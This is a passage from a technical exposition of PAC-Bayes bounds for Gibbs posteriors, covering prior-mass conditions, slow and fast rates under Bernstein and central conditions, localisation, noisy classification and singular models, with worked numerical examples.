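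Besides prior mass on B_r, that paper requires the hypotheses near θ* to have an excess loss with small variance, because the proof has to control the posterior's normalising constant on most samples and not just on average. This adds no restriction in the cube example, where the variance of the excess loss never exceeds the excess risk.

Khribch and Alquier apply the restricted prior to another measure of risk, the squared Hellinger distance between the true distribution and P_θ, which never exceeds 1. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the average risk of their posterior is at most

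104·H² + (384·d_π/n)·log(13ecn/(48·d_π)) + 192·log(1/δ)/n,

where H² is the risk of the best hypothesis. The rate is d_π log(n)/n, without the square root, because the noise in their loss shrinks near the best hypothesis. The constants are large. With d_π = 5, c = 1 and n = 10,000, the middle term alone is 1.4, which guarantees nothing. In a misspecified model, the factor 104 also means that the bound does not tend to the best attainable risk.

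They also treat variational approximations, where the restricted prior usually can't be used because it rarely belongs to the approximating family. Instead, the family must contain some distribution with average risk at most 1/n and divergence at most d_π log n from the prior. For a Gaussian family, this is an extra assumption that needs checking.

### Why parametric models satisfy it

Suppose Θ is a region of d-dimensional space and θ* lies inside it. Three facts give the condition.

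A Euclidean ball of radius s has volume V_d·s^d, where V_d depends only on d. If the prior density is at least p_0 on the ball of radius s around θ*, that ball has prior mass at least p_0·V_d·s^d. The same lower bound holds for B_r if the ball fits inside it, and how large s can be depends on how quickly the risk rises away from θ*.

If the risk is Lipschitz, meaning that R(θ) − R(θ*) ≤ L||θ − θ*|| for some L, then B_r contains the ball of radius r/L around θ*. B_r therefore has prior mass at least p_0·V_d·(r/L)^d, so the exponent of r is d. If instead R(θ) − R(θ*) ≤ M||θ − θ*||² near θ*, then for small r the ball has radius √(r/M), which is larger than r/L. The mass is then at least p_0·V_d·(r/M)^(d/2), and the exponent is d/2.

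The quadratic case is typical because the gradient of a smooth risk is zero at a minimum inside Θ, so the risk rises quadratically near that minimum. For regression with squared loss, *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) writes the excess risk as the mean squared difference between the predictions of a hypothesis and those of the best one. If predictions change by at most a constant times ||θ − θ*||, the excess risk has a quadratic upper bound, and the exponent is at most d/2. The exponent can be smaller in singular models, where some changes of θ barely affect the predictions.

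A loss with a kink can still have a smooth risk. For example, the best hypothesis under the absolute loss |x − θ| in one dimension is the median. If x has a continuous density that is positive at the median, averaging over x smooths out the kink, and the risk is quadratic near the median. Martin and Syring use this kind of argument to show that a prior density bounded away from 0 near θ* is enough for the Gibbs posterior to concentrate at the rate 1/√n in the distance to θ*. But if more than half of the data equal θ*, the risk also has a kink and rises linearly, so the exponent is 1 instead of 1/2.

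One of Alquier's examples takes a Lipschitz loss and a uniform prior on a ball Θ of radius B. Even if θ* lies on the edge of Θ, some ball of radius s inside Θ contains θ*, and all its points are within 2s of θ*. Setting s = r/(2L), where L is the Lipschitz constant, gives π(B_r) ≥ (r/(2BL))^d, so the condition holds with c = 2BL wherever θ* is in Θ.

A Lipschitz bound is often easier to prove than a quadratic one, and it still gives a valid, though weaker, guarantee when the risk is quadratic.

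### The running example

In the cube example, the prior is uniform on [−1,1]^d and B_r consists of the points of the cube within distance 2√(dr) of θ*. That ball contains the box that extends 2√r to either side of θ* in every coordinate, because the corners of the box are at distance exactly 2√r·√d. If the box fits inside the cube, it occupies a fraction (4√r/2)^d of it, so

π(B_r) ≥ (4r)^(d/2).

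The condition holds with d_π = d/2 and c = 1/4. If θ* is at distance t from the nearest face, the box fits as long as r ≤ t²/4, so r_0 = t²/4.

For d = 10 and n = 10,000, the guarantee is (5/λ) log(eλ/20) + λ/80,000. Setting the derivative to zero gives λ² = 400,000·log(λ/20), and the minimum is at λ ≈ 1,290. At this value the restricted prior has r = 5/1,290 ≈ 0.0039. Its box extends 0.12 either side of θ*, so the calculation applies if every coordinate of θ* is at least that far from the faces. The two terms are 0.020 and 0.016, so the excess risk of the randomised predictor, averaged over samples, is at most 0.036.

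The whole ball has mass 2.55·(10r)⁵, about 250 times that of the box, and using this mass instead lowers the guarantee to 0.031. The exact infimum over all ρ gives the 0.030 found earlier. Restricting the prior to the ball therefore loosens the guarantee very little here, and the crude estimate of the ball's mass loosens it more.

Now put θ* in a corner. Since θ* is the mean of x, this can only happen if every data point sits in that corner, so it is a limiting case, but a mean very close to the corner costs almost as much. In each coordinate only half of the box lies inside the cube. Its mass falls by a factor 2^d, or 1,024, to

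π(B_r) ≥ r^(d/2).

The exponent stays at 5, while c goes from 1/4 to 1. The best λ is then about 1,510, and the guarantee is 0.041.

| Position of θ* | Restricted prior, box estimate | Exact infimum |
|---|---|---|
| Well inside the cube | 0.036 (λ ≈ 1,290) | 0.030 (λ ≈ 990) |
| In a corner | 0.041 (λ ≈ 1,510) | 0.036 (λ ≈ 1,280) |

Reducing the prior mass by a factor of a thousand adds only 0.005 to the bound, because the bound depends on the logarithm of the mass divided by λ. Each coordinate of θ* that lies on a face adds log 2 ≈ 0.7 to the divergence, regardless of the other coordinates.

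The exponent matters more. The risk in this example is also Lipschitz with L = 1/√d, and using only that fact gives π(B_r) ≥ r^d, with exponent 10. The guarantee for θ* inside the cube would then be 0.056 instead of 0.036. With the quadratic exponent, the high-probability form of the oracle inequality gives 0.073 at δ = 0.05.

The bound shrinks slowly as n grows. With a million examples, the best λ is about 16,400 and the guarantee is 0.0044. Using 100 times as much data has divided the bound by 8.2 instead of the 10 that a pure 1/√n rate would give, because of the logarithm.

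### What breaks the condition

Each part of the verification can fail, with different effects.

If the prior density vanishes at θ* like ||θ − θ*||^a, a ball of radius s around θ* has mass of order s^(d+a). For a quadratic risk, the condition still holds, but with the worse exponent (d+a)/2 instead of d/2. If the density vanishes faster than any power, the condition fails. For example, when the density is proportional to exp(−1/||θ − θ*||), the divergence of the restricted prior grows like 1/√r instead of log(1/r), and the best guarantee from the slow-rate inequality decreases only like n^(−2/5).

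If θ* lies outside the support of the prior, π(B_r) is zero for small r. Suppose the prior in the cube example were uniform on [−1/2, 1/2]^d and the mean were 0.6 in every coordinate. The Gibbs posterior has no mass outside the smaller cube, however large n is, so its excess risk can never drop below 0.1²/4 = 0.0025. The theory still applies if the comparison is with the best hypothesis in the support, which is the corner nearest the mean. The gradient of the risk is nonzero at that corner, so the risk rises linearly as θ moves into the smaller cube. For small r the exponent is therefore d = 10, compared with 5 under the original prior. If the mean were instead at a corner of the full cube, the gradient there would be zero.

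A prior with unbounded support covers every θ*, but its density may be tiny there. Alquier works this out for a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance σ² in each coordinate. Instead of the restricted prior he takes ρ to be a Gaussian centred at θ* with variance s², whose divergence is

||θ*||²/(2σ²) + (d/2)·[s²/σ² − 1 + log(σ²/s²)].

With s = σ/√n, the bracket contributes about (d/2) log n. The first term grows with the square of the distance ||θ*||, and more data does not reduce it. A Student prior has heavier tails, so the distance enters through log||θ*|| instead. For d = 10, σ = 1 and ||θ*|| = 30, the Gaussian density at θ* is lower than at the centre by a factor of exp(450). For a multivariate Student prior with three degrees of freedom, the factor is about exp(37). Dividing the exponents by λ = 1,290 gives 0.35 and 0.03 on the risk scale. If the risk is quadratic, the exponent in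 the prior-mass condition is d/2 under both priors for any single θ*. The constant c depends on the prior and on θ*, and a Gaussian prior satisfies the condition for each θ* but not with one c for all of them.

Finally, the number of parameters may grow with the sample. The rate √(d_π log(n)/n) tends to zero only if d grows more slowly than n/log n, and in a finite sample the guarantee can become useless before d reaches that size. With d = 100 and n still 10,000, the guarantee in the cube example is 0.099. This is useless if θ* is at the centre, because a hypothesis drawn from the prior without any data then has an average excess risk of only 1/12, or 0.083. When Θ is a space of functions, π(B_r) typically shrinks exponentially fast and no finite d_π satisfies the condition. Statisticians then use a weaker condition due to Ghosal, Ghosh and van der Vaart. *Asymptotics of Gibbs Posterior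 Measures on Infinite-Dimensional Hypothesis Spaces* (2026) replaces that condition with a bound on a certain average of the excess risk.

### Catoni's own dimension

The quantity that Catoni himself called a dimension is not the exponent in the prior-mass condition. For β > 0, let the Gibbs prior π_β be the distribution proportional to exp(−βR(θ)) π(dθ). It has the form of a Gibbs posterior, but with the true risk in place of the training loss, so nobody can sample from it. In the simplest case, Catoni's dimension is

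sup over β > 0 of β·E_{π_β}[R(θ) − R(θ*)].

The dimension is finite if the average excess risk under the Gibbs prior falls at least as fast as 1/β. In the cube example, π_β is a Gaussian with variance 2d/β in each coordinate, truncated to the cube. Without truncation, each coordinate contributes 1/2 to β times the average excess risk, and truncation can only lower this. The same calculation gives the equipartition theorem in physics, where each quadratic term in the energy contributes kT/2 on average. The dimension is therefore d/2 = 5. It is the same when θ* is in a corner, because cutting a Gaussian in half at its centre doesn't change the mean squared distance from the centre.

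A finite value of Catoni's own dimension implies the prior-mass condition with the same exponent. Call the value D. By Markov's inequality, π_β gives at least half its mass to hypotheses with excess risk at most r = 2D/β. On the other hand, the mass that π_β gives to B_r is at most π(B_r) divided by E_π[exp(−β(R − R*))], where R* stands for R(θ*), so π(B_r) is at least half of that average. The derivative of −log E_π[exp(−β(R − R*))] with respect to β is the average excess risk under π_β, which is at most D/β and, for a loss between 0 and 1, also at most 1. Integrating from 0 to β, as Alquier does, shows that the average of the exponential is at least (D/(eβ))^D for β ≥ D. With β = 2D/r, this gives

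π(B_r) ≥ (1/2)·(r/(2e))^D.

The factor 1/2 only changes the constant c.

The reverse implication fails. The prior-mass condition gives only β·E_{π_β}[R − R*] ≤ d_π log(ecβ/d_π), and the left side can grow without limit. Suppose the hypotheses have excess risks 1/2, 1/4, 1/16, 1/256 and so on, each the square of the one before. Each hypothesis after the first has a prior weight equal to the excess risk of its predecessor, and the first has the remaining weight. Then π(B_r) ≥ r for every r up to 1, so the condition holds with d_π = 1. At the value of β where two neighbours in the list have equal weight under π_β, β times the average excess risk is at least about half the log of the ratio of their prior weights. This ratio grows without limit along the list, so Catoni's dimension is infinite. The example needs a prior whose mass piles up at widely separated levels of risk. A smooth density in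 a regular model does not do this, and in that case d_π and Catoni's dimension coincide.

The stronger requirement is worth having, because a finite value of Catoni's own dimension allows a bound without the log n factor.

Catoni's general definition also allows a margin η ≥ 0. It replaces R(θ*) with the essential infimum of the risk under π, the lowest level with positive prior mass arbitrarily close to it, and subtracts η from the excess risk. The resulting dimension d_η is at most −log π(R ≤ essential infimum + η), so it is finite for every η > 0 and any prior, even if θ* lies outside the support. The risk bound then has η as an extra term. In typical parametric models one can set η = 0. If d_η grows without limit as η shrinks, the best η balances the extra term against the dimension, as r does for the restricted prior.

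## Slow rates, fast rates and the learning rate

Under the prior-mass condition, the excess risk of the randomised predictor, averaged over samples, is at most

(d_π/λ) log(ecλ/d_π) + λ/(8n).

Raising λ lowers the first term and raises the second, so the rate depends on λ as well as on the prior.

### The slow rate

The best λ is of order √(n·d_π·log n) and gives the slow rate √(d_π log(n)/n). Any λ proportional to √n also makes the bound fall like 1/√n, up to a logarithm, but the bound can grow faster with the dimension d_π. For example, with λ = √n the first term is of order d_π log(n)/√n, which is linear in d_π.

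In the cube example with d = 10 and n = 10,000, the guarantee for a θ* near the centre is 0.13 at λ = 100, 0.036 at λ = 1,290 and 0.13 again at λ = 10,000. A guarantee of 0.13 is useless, since a random draw from the prior already achieves 0.083 when θ* is at the centre.

Tuning λ on a grid does not require knowing d_π. *Self-normalized Bernstein Inequalities for Regenerative Processes and Applications to Learning Without Independence* (2026) extends the method to dependent data from processes that restart at random times. Under the prior-mass condition, the selected Gibbs posterior still reaches the rate √(d_π log(n)/n).

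### Why 1/√n is the limit in general

Suppose the labels are coin flips that come up 1 with probability either 1/2 + ε or 1/2 − ε, and Θ holds two classifiers, one that always predicts 1 and one that always predicts 0. The worse classifier has excess risk 2ε. Let ε = 1/(4√n). The expected number of 1s is then half a standard deviation away from n/2, so the sample is weak evidence of which way the coin is biased. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance between the two sample distributions is at most about 1/2. Any learning rule therefore has probability at least about 1/4 of choosing the wrong classifier in one of the two cases, and its average excess risk in that case is at least about 1/(8√n).

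A uniform prior gives each classifier half of the mass, so π(B_r) is at least 1/2 for every r, and a lack of prior mass cannot explain the slow rate. The rate is slow because the two classifiers disagree on every example, so their losses always differ by 1, while their risks differ by only 1/(2√n). Alquier concludes that one cannot beat 1/√n in the worst case, but quite often can.

### The Bernstein condition

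Faster rates are possible when the loss of θ becomes harder to distinguish from the loss of θ* on every example, and not just on average, as θ gets close to optimal. The Bernstein condition makes this precise. There is a constant K such that, for every θ in Θ,

E[(ℓ(θ, x) − ℓ(θ*, x))²] ≤ K·(R(θ) − R(θ*)).

In the coin example, the left side is 1 for the worse classifier, so K must be at least 1/(2ε). This lower bound is constant for a fixed coin but grows like √n when ε shrinks like 1/√n.

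The condition changes the first step in the derivation of the bound. Hoeffding's lemma controlled the loss of each θ separately, and its correction λ²/(8n) was the same for every θ. The new argument controls the difference from the loss of θ*. Write Δ for the excess risk R(θ) − R(θ*) and U for ℓ(θ*, x) − ℓ(θ, x). If losses lie between 0 and 1, U is at most 1, and its mean is −Δ. Define g(t) = (e^t − 1 − t)/t². This function is increasing, so e^(tu) ≤ 1 + tu + g(t)t²u² for every u ≤ 1 and t > 0. Averaging over x, applying the Bernstein condition and using 1 + z ≤ e^z gives

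E[exp(tU)] ≤ 1 − tΔ + g(t)t²KΔ ≤ exp(−tΔ(1 − K·g(t)·t)).

Set t = λ/n and multiply the n independent factors:

E_S[exp(−λ(R_n(θ) − R_n(θ*)))] ≤ exp(−λΔ(1 − K·g(λ/n)·λ/n)).

The correction for noise is now proportional to Δ, so it vanishes at θ* and we can absorb it into the excess risk. Take λ = n/max(2K, 1). Then λ/n is at most 1, g(λ/n) is at most e − 2 ≈ 0.72, and Kλ/n is at most 1/2. The bracket is therefore at least 1/2, and

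E_S[exp(λΔ/2 − λ(R_n(θ) − R_n(θ*)))] ≤ 1.

The remaining steps are the same as before. Averaging over the prior, then using the Donsker–Varadhan formula, Jensen's inequality and the fact that the Gibbs posterior minimises the sum of training loss and weighted divergence, gives Alquier's theorem:

E_S[E_{ρ_λ}[R]] − R(θ*) ≤ 2·inf over ρ of { E_ρ[R] − R(θ*) + KL(ρ||π)/λ }.

The term λ/(8n) has gone. In exchange, the bound has a factor of 2 and λ can't exceed a fixed fraction of n. Under the prior-mass condition, the restricted prior with r = d_π/λ then gives

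E_S[E_{ρ_λ}[R]] − R(θ*) ≤ (2d_π/λ) log(ecλ/d_π), with λ = n/max(2K, 1).

The fast rate is d_π log(n)/n. For a finite class of M hypotheses with a uniform prior, the bound is 2·max(2K, 1)·log(M)/n. With 100 classifiers, 1,000 examples and K = 1, the bound is 0.018, compared with 0.048 from the slow-rate inequality.

### Constants in the running example

In the cube example, the excess loss is the inner product of θ* − θ and 2x − θ − θ*, divided by 4d. Since 2x − θ − θ* has length at most 4√d, the squared excess loss is at most ||θ − θ*||²/d. This bound is four times the excess risk, so K = 4 and λ = n/8.

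A sharper estimate is available. The variance of the excess loss never exceeds the excess risk Δ, and the second moment is the variance plus Δ². Since Δ is at most 1, the condition also holds with K = 2, which allows λ = n/4. The guarantees for d = 10, with d_π = 5 and c = 1/4, are:

| n | Slow-rate bound | Fast-rate bound, K = 4 | Fast-rate bound, K = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.036 | 0.041 | 0.023 |
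| 1,000,000 | 0.0044 | 0.0008 | 0.0004 |

At n = 10,000 and K = 4, the fast-rate bound is no better than the slow-rate bound. It uses λ = 1,250, close to the 1,290 that minimises the slow-rate bound, so both bounds apply to nearly the same Gibbs posterior. The divergence and the risk of the restricted prior together contribute 0.0205. The slow-rate bound adds 0.0156 for noise, giving 0.0361, while the fast-rate bound doubles the 0.0205 to 0.0410.

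With a million examples the predictors differ too, because the fast-rate theorem uses λ = 125,000 and the slow-rate bound is smallest at λ ≈ 16,400. Spreading around the sample mean adds d/(2λ) to the randomised predictor's risk, which is 0.00004 in the first case and 0.0003 in the second.

### When the condition holds

If the best hypothesis makes no errors, the Bernstein condition holds with K = 1. The excess loss is then just the loss of θ, which lies between 0 and 1, so its square is no larger than the loss itself.

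The Bernstein condition can also hold when labels are noisy. Suppose that, at every input, the probability of label 1 is at least τ away from 1/2, and that Θ contains the best possible classifier, θ*. Wherever θ disagrees with θ*, its expected loss is at least 2τ higher, so its excess risk is at least 2τ times the probability of disagreement. The squared excess loss is 1 where they disagree and 0 elsewhere, so the condition holds with K = 1/(2τ). If the true label is flipped 10% of the time, τ is 0.4 and K is 1.25. Alquier credits the general link between such margins and the Bernstein condition to Mammen and Tsybakov.

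For numerical forecasts, curvature in the loss has the same effect. Alquier gives a short proof due to Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe. Suppose Θ is convex, the loss has Lipschitz constant L, and the loss at the midpoint of θ and θ* is below the average of the losses at θ and θ* by a gap of at least ||θ − θ*||²/(8α). Then the squared excess loss is at most L²||θ − θ*||², which is at most 8L²α times the gap. Since Θ is convex, it contains the midpoint, so the midpoint's risk is at least R(θ*) and the expected gap is at most half the excess risk. This proves the condition with K = 4L²α. In the cube example, L² = 1/d and α = 2d, so this argument gives K = 8.

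The convexity of the set of allowed predictions matters here. If a forecaster may predict only −1 or 1 for an outcome that is −1 or 1 with nearly equal probability, squared loss behaves just like the 0–1 loss in the coin example, and no moderate K works.

If the second moment of the excess loss is at most K times the a-th power of the excess risk, for some a between 0 and 1, then λ should be of order n^(1/(2−a)), and the excess risk falls like n^(−1/(2−a)), up to logarithms. Setting a = 0 gives the slow rate, a = 1 gives the fast rate, and a = 1/2 gives an intermediate rate of n^(−2/3). Alquier notes that these rates are minimax optimal, meaning that no method improves on them for the worst distribution in the class.

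The right λ depends on K and a, which depend on the unknown distribution P. Minimising an empirical bound over a grid of λ values doesn't fully solve this, because the inequality behind the fast rate contains R_n(θ*), which can't be computed without knowing θ*. The empirical PAC-Bayes bounds covered earlier reach the rate 1/n only when the training error is close to zero.

### Localisation

Both rates contain a factor of log n because the posterior is compared with the fixed prior π. Catoni removed this factor by comparing the posterior with the Gibbs prior π_β. Since π_β does not depend on the sample, it can replace π when we average the exponential moment over hypotheses. The learner still computes the Gibbs posterior from π, and π_β appears only in the proof.

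The two divergences satisfy

KL(ρ||π_β) = KL(ρ||π) + β·(E_ρ[R] − R(θ*)) + log E_π[exp(−β(R(θ) − R(θ*)))].

The middle term is a multiple of the excess risk, so we can move it to the left-hand side of the bound as long as β is small enough compared with λ. Under the Bernstein condition, with λ = n/max(2K, 1) and β = λ/4, Alquier obtains

E_S[E_{ρ_λ}[R]] − R(θ*) ≤ inf over ρ of { 3(E_ρ[R] − R(θ*)) + 4KL(ρ||π_β)/λ }.

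Now take ρ = π_β. The divergence is zero, and only three times the average excess risk of π_β remains. If D is Catoni's own dimension, that average is at most D/β, so the bound is at most 3D/β, or

12·D·max(2K, 1)/n.

If we replace the Bernstein condition with Hoeffding's lemma, the same argument with β = λ/2 and λ = √(8nD) gives √(2D/n), which is the slow rate without the logarithmic factor.

In the cube example, D = 5. At a million examples, the localised fast bound with K = 4 is 0.0005, compared with 0.0008 before. At 10,000 examples it is 0.048, slightly worse than the 0.041 above, because removing the logarithm raised the constant from 2 to 12. The localised fast bound becomes smaller than the earlier one at about n = 24,000. The localised slow bound is 0.032 at 10,000 examples.

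Localisation also helps in finite classes. For a million classifiers with a uniform prior, K = 1 and n = 10,000, so that λ = 5,000, the earlier theorem gives a bound of 2·log(10⁶)/5,000 = 0.0055. If only ten of the classifiers, including the best, have excess risk below 0.05, the others have almost no weight under π_β, and the localised bound is about 4·log(10)/5,000 = 0.0018.

Catoni also proved an empirical version, in which a Gibbs distribution built from the training loss replaces π_β. This version has more parameters to calibrate, and Alquier knows of no application to neural networks.

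### The central condition

The Bernstein condition entered the proof only to bound the average of exp(−η(ℓ(θ, x) − ℓ(θ*, x))), where η = λ/n is the learning rate per example. Grünwald and Mehta (2016), in *Fast Rates for General Unbounded Loss Functions*, start from this average directly. Their strong central condition requires, for some η̄ > 0 and every θ,

E[exp(−η̄(ℓ(θ, x) − ℓ(θ*, x)))] ≤ 1.

Under the central condition, the probability that a worse hypothesis beats θ* on an example by a given margin decays exponentially with the margin. For bounded losses, the condition is equivalent to the Bernstein condition with a different constant, but it also applies to unbounded losses.

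Under the log loss in a well-specified model, the exponential with η̄ = 1 is the density ratio p_θ/p_θ*. Its average under p_θ* is 1, so the condition holds automatically. Misspecification can require a smaller η̄. If the model is a family of Gaussians with variance s² and unknown mean, and the data are Gaussian with variance σ², Grünwald and Mehta show that the condition holds exactly when η̄ ≤ s²/σ². A model with variance 1 for data with variance 4 therefore requires λ ≤ n/4, whereas Bayes' rule uses λ = n. They also cite linear regression experiments by Grünwald and van Ommen in which a smaller learning rate corrected the Bayes posterior's failure under misspecification.

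Checking the exponential average directly can pay off even for bounded losses. In the cube example the excess loss equals Δ minus a linear function of x. Applying Hoeffding's lemma to the linear part gives

E[exp(−η(ℓ(θ, x) − ℓ(θ*, x)))] ≤ exp(−ηΔ(1 − η/2)).

So the central condition holds for every η̄ up to 2. At η = 1 the right-hand side is exp(−Δ/2), which is the bound that the proof of the fast rate requires. We can therefore use λ = n instead of n/8, and the guarantee at 10,000 examples falls from 0.041 to 0.007.

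With unbounded losses, the central condition alone does not control the excess risk. It limits how often a bad hypothesis looks good, but a hypothesis may be bad only because of very rare, very large losses. In Grünwald and Mehta's example, θ* always has loss 1, while the j-th alternative has loss 2j with probability 1/j and loss 0 otherwise. Every alternative has excess risk 1, yet for large j a sample will almost certainly show it beating θ*. To exclude such cases they add the witness condition. For some constants u > 0 and c in (0, 1], the part of the excess loss that lies below u must account for at least a fraction c of the excess risk:

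E[(ℓ(θ, x) − ℓ(θ*, x))·1{ℓ(θ, x) − ℓ(θ*, x) ≤ u}] ≥ c·(R(θ) − R(θ*)).

Under both conditions, for every η < η̄, the average excess risk of the Gibbs posterior with λ = ηn is at most

[(ηu + 1)/(c(1 − η/η̄))] · inf over ρ of { E_ρ[R] − R(θ*) + KL(ρ||π)/λ }.

The factor in front tends to infinity as η approaches η̄, so in a well-specified model with η̄ = 1, the theorem covers every fractional posterior (η < 1) but not the Bayes posterior (η = 1). For fractional posteriors, the theorem requires only enough prior mass on B_r. Classical theorems about the Bayes posterior also require a limit on the size of the whole model.

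### Concentration and the variance of the excess loss

In *Gibbs posterior concentration rates under sub-exponential type losses*, Nicholas Syring and Ryan Martin prove results about where the posterior puts its mass, rather than bounds on the average risk. When the excess risk Δ measures distance, they require the exponential average to be at most exp(−CηΔ) for θ outside a neighbourhood of θ*, for some C > 0 and all small enough η. The inequality for the cube has this form, and Grünwald and Mehta's two conditions together imply Syring and Martin's condition.

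The posterior mass of a set A of bad hypotheses is a ratio N/D, where N is the integral of exp(−λ(R_n(θ) − R_n(θ*))) over A under the prior and D is the same integral over all of Θ. The condition on the loss makes N small on average. On most samples, the normalising constant D must also not be too small.

Small excess risk alone doesn't ensure this. A hypothesis contributes to D on a given sample only if its training loss on that sample is close to that of θ*. If its excess loss has variance v, the total over n examples typically moves by √(nv) around its mean. With a large v, the hypothesis contributes almost nothing on many samples, however small its excess risk. Syring and Martin therefore require prior mass on the smaller set G_r, where both the excess risk and the variance of the excess loss are at most r. On G_r the total excess loss has mean and variance at most nr, and a Chebyshev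 argument gives

D > (1/2)·π(G_r)·exp(−2λr), except with probability at most 1/(nr).

Grünwald and Mehta can work with B_r because their bound on the average risk involves only the average of −log D over samples, which Jensen's inequality reduces to the mean of the excess loss. Syring and Martin's stronger requirement gives a bound on the posterior mass far from θ* that shrinks like 1/(nr), whereas the bound they derive from Grünwald and Mehta's theorem can shrink arbitrarily slowly.

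Under the Bernstein condition with K ≥ 1, the extra requirement has little effect. Every hypothesis with excess risk at most r/K belongs to G_r, so the prior-mass condition also holds for G_r, with the same exponent and with cK in place of c.

Their theorems also cover the case where the upper limit on η is unknown. A constant η works if it is below the limit. A sequence that tends to zero will eventually fall below the limit, and if it shrinks slowly enough, the effect on the rate is negligible. An η estimated from the data gives the same rate as a valid deterministic sequence if, with probability tending to 1, it stays between half of that sequence and the sequence itself.

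When the loss is heavy-tailed, the exponential averages may be infinite. If the loss has s > 1 finite moments, Syring and Martin cap it at a level of order n^(1/s) and take λ of order n^(1−1/s). When the capped loss satisfies a Bernstein condition, the excess risk falls like n^(−(1−1/s)) up to logarithms, which is n^(−3/4) for four moments. *Generalization Bounds via Vector-Valued $L_p$ Correlation $V_\alpha$* (2026) gives an information-theoretic bound with the same exponent on the gap between training loss and risk, for losses with between one and two finite moments. *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2025) lists earlier PAC-Bayes results for heavy tails, including a bound by Holland that replaces the training loss with another estimate of the risk and needs only second and third moments. Heavy tails do not always slow learning down. Grünwald and Mehta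 show that squared loss over a convex class of bounded predictions satisfies the Bernstein condition if the outcome's second moment, given the input, is bounded.

### Noisy classification: when prior mass is not enough

Zhu, Ohannessian and Srebro (2026), in *Overfitting and Generalizing with (PAC) Bayesian Prediction in Noisy Binary Classification*, study what happens when the learning rate is too large. Their rule chooses the posterior ρ that minimises

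n·H(E_ρ[R_n]) + w·KL(ρ||π),

among posteriors with training error at most 1/2. Here H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p) is the entropy of a biased coin, and they measure the divergence in bits as well. The weight w takes the place of the learning rate, but in the opposite direction, since a large w keeps ρ close to the prior.

With w = 1, the rule gives the same posterior as a Bayesian procedure. The model is that a classifier h produces each label, which is then flipped independently with an unknown probability. The procedure estimates that probability by maximising the marginal likelihood, then applies Bayes' rule to h.

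The minimiser is a Gibbs posterior for any w. If its own average training error is L, its learning rate in the notation used so far is

λ = (n/w)·log((1−L)/L),

with the natural logarithm. At w = 1 and L = 0.1, λ is 2.2n. A posterior with a lower training error has an even higher λ, without limit as L tends to zero.

Zhu and colleagues calculate exactly how badly the rule can do as n tends to infinity, when some posterior with a bounded divergence from the prior has error L*. For w ≤ 1 the worst-case limit is

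1 − 2^(−H(L*)/w).

When the best classifier is wrong on 10% of new examples (L* = 0.1), the entropy is 0.469 bits, so with w = 1 the limit is 1 − 2^(−0.469) = 0.278. The rule's error rate can stay arbitrarily close to 27.8% however much data it receives.

We can recover the formula by counting bits. The construction has one good classifier with error 0.1 and prior weight 1/10, and an endless list of bad classifiers with error L′, whose prior weights fall off only a little faster than 1/i. The good classifier adds 0.469n bits to the objective for its training errors and 3.3 bits for its prior weight. A given bad classifier makes no training errors with probability (1−L′)^n, so the first one with no errors appears about (1−L′)^(−n) places down the list. Its prior weight adds about n·log₂(1/(1−L′)) bits, and its training errors add none. For L′ = 0.27 that is 0.454n bits, less than 0.469n, so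 for large n the rule selects a bad classifier. The terms proportional to n are equal at L′ = 0.278.

A fixed w above 1 reduces the damage but doesn't remove it. For L* = 0.1 and w = 5, the worst-case limit is 0.122. The limit equals L* only if w grows with n. Zhu and colleagues prove that the rule is consistent, meaning that its error tends to at most L*, whenever w grows without bound but more slowly than n/log n. Their bound on the excess error has a term of order 1/w for overfitting and a term of order w(KL + log n)/n for staying too close to the prior. The best w is therefore of order √n, up to logarithms, which gives an excess error of order 1/√n and λ of order √n, as in the slow-rate analysis. If w grows faster than n, λ tends to zero and the posterior returns to the prior.

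The prior in this construction gives the best classifier weight 1/10 for every n, so π(B_r) is at least 1/10 for every r, and the infimum in the oracle inequality is at most log(10)/λ above the best risk. But the slow-rate inequality also contains the term λ/(8n), which is 0.275 at λ = 2.2n and does not shrink as n grows. A small risk therefore requires a suitable λ as well as prior mass near the optimum.

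The same prior works well with a smaller learning rate. When L′ = 0.27, a bad classifier and the good one disagree with probability at most 0.37, because at least one of them must be wrong whenever they disagree. The bad classifier's excess risk is 0.17, so the Bernstein condition holds with K = 2.2. Alquier's theorem with λ = n/4.4, about a tenth of 2.2n, then bounds the average excess risk by about 20/n. No fixed fraction of n works as λ for every problem, because the bad classifiers may have errors just above 0.1, which makes K much larger. Therefore w has to grow for the guarantee to hold for every distribution.

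The failure depends on misspecification. The model assumes label noise is independent of the input, but in the construction the other classifiers carry information about the label that the good one misses. If the model were correct, the central condition would hold with η̄ = 1. Zhu and colleagues show that the inconsistency also affects the full Bayesian posterior, which averages over the noise level instead of estimating it, and that no prior on the noise level avoids it unless that prior changes with n. They prove consistency only for the rule that estimates the noise level. It is an open question whether a growing w also makes the full Bayesian version consistent.

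## Singular models and manifolds: when the exponent is not the parameter count

The exponent d/2 came from fitting a ball around θ* inside B_r. The ball's prior mass is a lower bound on π(B_r), but a loose one when many parameters give the same predictions, because B_r then stretches far beyond any such ball. Setting d to the number of coordinates is also wrong when Θ is a curved surface such as a sphere, because θ can move in fewer directions than it has coordinates.

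### A product of two weights

Suppose a model predicts y by abx, where x is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the prior on (a, b) is uniform over [−1,1]². If y is standard normal noise independent of x, the best prediction under squared loss is zero and the excess risk is (ab)². The optimal hypotheses are the points with a = 0 or b = 0, which form a cross.

B_r is the set where |ab| ≤ √r. If |a| is at most √r, every b qualifies. For larger |a|, the share of b values that qualify is √r/|a|. Averaging over |a|, which is uniform on [0,1], gives

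π(B_r) = √r + ∫ from √r to 1 of (√r/u) du = √r·(1 + ½ log(1/r)).

The prior-mass condition therefore holds with d_π = 1/2 and c = 1, although d/2 is 1. The table compares this with a regular two-parameter model whose excess risk is a² + b².

| r | π(B_r) for (ab)² | π(B_r) for a² + b² |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 0.33 | 0.0079 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.056 | 0.000079 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.0079 | 0.00000079 |

At r = 10⁻⁶ the restricted prior has divergence 4.8 in the first model and 14.1 in the second. A ball around a typical optimum such as (1/2, 0) would give exponent 1, because it restricts a even though changing a there does not increase the loss.

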